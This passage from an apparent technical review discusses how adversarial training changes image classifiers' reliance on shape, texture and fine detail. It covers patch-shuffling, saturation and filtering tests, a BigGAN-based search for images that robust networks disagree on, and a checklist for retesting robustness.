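| Adversarial, 4/255 | 72.22 | 20.10 | 68.54 | 26.45 | 8.18 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 66.41 | 31.16 | 58.13 | 20.14 | 7.70 |

Lower overall accuracy could explain part of the change. On the 2×2 grid, the network trained at 8/255 scored 26.6 points below the standard network, and the underfitted network scored 9.2 points below the standard network, so lower overall accuracy could account for about a third of the gap. On the 4×4 grid, it could account for 18.1 of the 31.4 points, or more than half. On the 8×8 grid, the underfitted network did worse than the adversarially trained one, so there is no sign of an additional loss from adversarial training.

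The network trained at 4/255 is stronger evidence that lower accuracy isn't the whole explanation. It was more accurate than the underfitted network on ordinary images but scored 7 points lower on both the 2×2 and the 4×4 grids. The result was similar on Tiny ImageNet, where the network trained at 4/255 had slightly higher ordinary accuracy than the underfitted one (61.85% against 60.05%) but scored about 10 points lower after 2×2 shuffling.

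Greater sensitivity to shuffling doesn't prove that the network has learned to use configuration. Adversarial training left the Configural Shape Score about the same, which counts against that explanation. The network may instead rely on larger or stronger contours, which the grid cuts through. The artificial edges at the seams may also disturb it more. Zhang and Zhu did not test unshuffled images with only the grid lines added, which would have helped separate these explanations.

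The change doesn't bring the network's tolerance of shuffling closer to people's, either. People in Burgert and colleagues' experiment lost very little accuracy after 3×3 shuffling, while the network trained at 8/255 kept only 58% of its correct answers on the coarser 2×2 grid. The images and categories differed, but the gap is large. The two failures therefore seem to share one cause, reliance on small local features, but adversarial training does not correct the network's weak use of configuration.

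### Texture, contrast and fine detail

Zhang and Zhu also altered the texture of images while keeping most of their outlines. They repainted photographs in the styles of paintings, and increased saturation by pushing every pixel value v towards 0 or 1:

v′ = ½ + ½ · sign(2v − 1) · |2v − 1|^(2/p)

At p = 2 the image stays the same. At p = 8 a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.83. At p = 1,024 almost every value becomes nearly 0 or 1, which removes gentle shading but keeps strong edges.

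A third test used a low-pass filter to keep the broad wave patterns described earlier and a high-pass filter to keep the fine ones. For the Caltech-256 images that each network originally classified correctly, the table gives the percentage it still classified correctly after the images were altered. The adversarially trained network in the first two columns had a training budget of 8/255. For the filtered images, Zhang and Zhu specify only that the training used PGD with an L∞ budget.

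| Training | Repainted | Saturated, p = 1,024 | Low-pass | High-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.83 | 20.03 | 15.8 | 16.5 |
| Standard, underfitted | 9.75 | 23.08 | 14.5 | 17.6 |
| Adversarial | 19.75 | 51.91 | 71.1 | 3.6 |

The improvement on repainted images is small, and the adversarially trained network still misclassified about four fifths of them. The improvement is larger on Tiny ImageNet, where the score rose from 7.25% to 18.81%. The difference on saturated images is much clearer, and comparison with the underfitted network shows that low accuracy on ordinary images doesn't cause it.

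Adversarial training changes results most on the filtered images. Fine detail in natural photographs is faint, so an attacker with a small budget can erase or reverse much of it. A network trained against such an attacker has to rely on broader and stronger patterns. The training does not make the network more tolerant of missing information in general. When Zhang and Zhu removed waves at random, the standard network scored 73.5% and the adversarially trained one 73.4%.

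### Evidence that robust networks see more as people do

Some researchers have argued that adversarial training makes networks see more like people do. Part of the evidence comes from Zhang and Zhu, who averaged the gradient over 100 noisy copies of each image and displayed the result as a map. The maps were noisy for standard networks, but for adversarially trained networks they mostly followed the contours of the object, even when the image had been repainted or saturated.

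These maps depend on the kind of attack used in training. Zhang and Zhu also trained a network against slight distortions of an image's geometry, and its maps differed from the PGD-trained network's about as much as the standard network's did. Gradient maps are also limited evidence about recognition, because they show which pixels affect the output when changed slightly but not how the network combines them. A network can therefore respond to contours without using the overall shape.

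Experiments with people provide more direct evidence. Reznik and colleagues cite studies by Tsipras, Feather, Gaziv and their colleagues in which altering images to change an adversarially trained network's output or internal activity also affected human judgements. Other studies found effects on activity in monkeys' visual cortex. In 2020, Golan and colleagues made images that a standard and a robust network classified differently, and people's judgements tended to match the robust network's.

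Reznik and colleagues accept these findings but argue that a partial overlap in how networks and people respond to images could produce them. The two may respond to many of the same changes and still draw the boundary between two categories in different places.

### Images that make robust networks disagree

Reznik and colleagues compared these boundaries by searching for images that two robust networks would classify differently, then asking people which network was right. They used two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-L. All four had been adversarially trained on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 4/255.

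The images came from BigGAN, a generative network that turns a list of random numbers and a choice of class into a picture. Each search began with two networks and two classes, such as "lion" for the first network and "race car" for the second. CMA-ES, the gradient-free search that MAPS used for rendered scenes, adjusted 128 numbers that control the picture and two that set the mixture of classes. In each round it tried 22 candidates and looked for the lowest value of

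−log p₁(lion) − log p₂(race car)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks assign. If both are 0.9, the sum is 0.21. If the first is 0.9 and the second 0.1, it is 2.41. The search therefore favours pictures that each network confidently assigns to a different class. Working through BigGAN kept the pictures object-like, whereas earlier searches that changed pixels directly had often produced images people couldn't recognise.

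Four networks form six pairs, and eight classes form 56 ordered pairs. Reznik and colleagues kept three images for each combination of network pair and class pair, giving 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images. Sixty people each judged 168 of them, so every image received ten judgements. Participants chose between the two classes and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

On images built to make a given network disagree with another, its agreement with people was close to the 50% expected from guessing:

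| Network | Agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8 |
| Swin-L | 49.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 48.6 |

The images were clear enough for people to classify consistently. A participant's choice matched the majority answer of the other nine people who saw the image 85.0–86.8% of the time. Even on images that all ten people classified the same way, the networks' answers matched theirs only 45.3–54.5% of the time.

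People and the networks agreed slightly more when the score also counted how confident each was. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, ConvNeXt-L scored 0.15 and ResNet-101 scored 0.10. The two transformers' scores were not reliably above zero, but the differences between the four networks were too small to show that the convolutional ones agreed more with people.

### What chance agreement means

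The two networks give opposite answers on every image, so exactly one of them agrees with whichever class a person chooses. Because of this design, the four networks together must average 50% agreement, however similar they are to people.

However, the design allowed individual networks to score far from 50%. If one network's category boundaries had matched people's, people would have sided with it in most of its disagreements, and the other networks would have scored below 50%. Reznik and colleagues simulated this case and found that such a network would have agreed with people 85.5–87.9% of the time, which none of the four networks came close to doing. The result shows that none of them matches human categories well, but it can't show how far they are from people on average.

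Images built against other networks give a better estimate of how often a network agrees with people. On images from pairs that did not include the network being tested, the four networks agreed with people 64.6–72.0% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. These agreed with an individual participant 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

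This comparison is also fairer to the networks, because nobody had searched for images that would mislead a particular participant. Such a search might reveal weaknesses in people too. But the 67.3% doesn't measure agreement on ordinary photographs, because two robust networks disagreed on every image.

Among the 17 networks, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree more with people, though with so few networks the test could have missed a moderate relationship. The experiment included no standard networks, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that adversarial training brings networks somewhat closer to people, but it shows that a large difference remains. One likely reason is that adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of its training images, and the pictures in this experiment were not limited to that region.

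### What to retest

After adversarial training, the tester should first measure the model's accuracy on ordinary images and compare it with the accuracy of the same architecture trained on the same data without the attack. Accuracy for each class is useful too, because an average can hide a large loss in a few classes.

A robustness test needs a stronger attack than the one used in training. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* trained one transformer against a single-step attack. The model scored 52.22% under ten steps of PGD, but its final robust accuracy was only 43.78%. Training it with two steps raised the final accuracy to 47.60%. Testers should run AutoAttack and, if the network contains any unusual operation, an attack adapted to it, as the MeanSparse results show.

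Robustness needs to be tested separately under each norm. Wang and colleagues list a ConvNeXt-B trained for L∞ perturbations that had a robust accuracy of 55.8% against L∞ perturbations of size 4/255, 44.7% against L2 perturbations of size 2, and 21.2% against L1 perturbations of size 75 (the sum of all the absolute changes). Their own billion-weight transformer did better, but fell from 71.0% under L∞ to 46.7% under L1. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework that automates robustness tests, includes all three norms because testing only one can hide a network's worst failures.

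Fog and low contrast deserve particular attention because an adversarially trained network depends more on broad patterns. In the documentation for *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on images with heavy fog. The standard network classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image damage, so an average can hide this drop, and the tester should report each kind separately.

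Tests should also include changes of background and viewpoint, since Perturber's users suspected that adversarial training introduced new weaknesses to both, and other tests have supported this for backgrounds. Rendered scenes let the tester show the network exactly the same views before and after adversarial training and compare the results.

A shuffled-patch test should include an underfitted standard network of similar accuracy and a version of each image with only the artificial lines. A lower score after shuffling should count as better use of shape only if the network also does better on object anagrams.

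The tester should also check for excessive invariance, which training at a fixed budget can increase. One way is to collect images altered within the training budget that people assign to a new class, and check whether the network's answer changes too. If the network's intended use requires it to agree with human judgement, people should label a sample of the difficult images, including some found by searching against that network. Reznik and colleagues' networks appeared to match people much more closely on images built against other networks than on images built against the network being tested.
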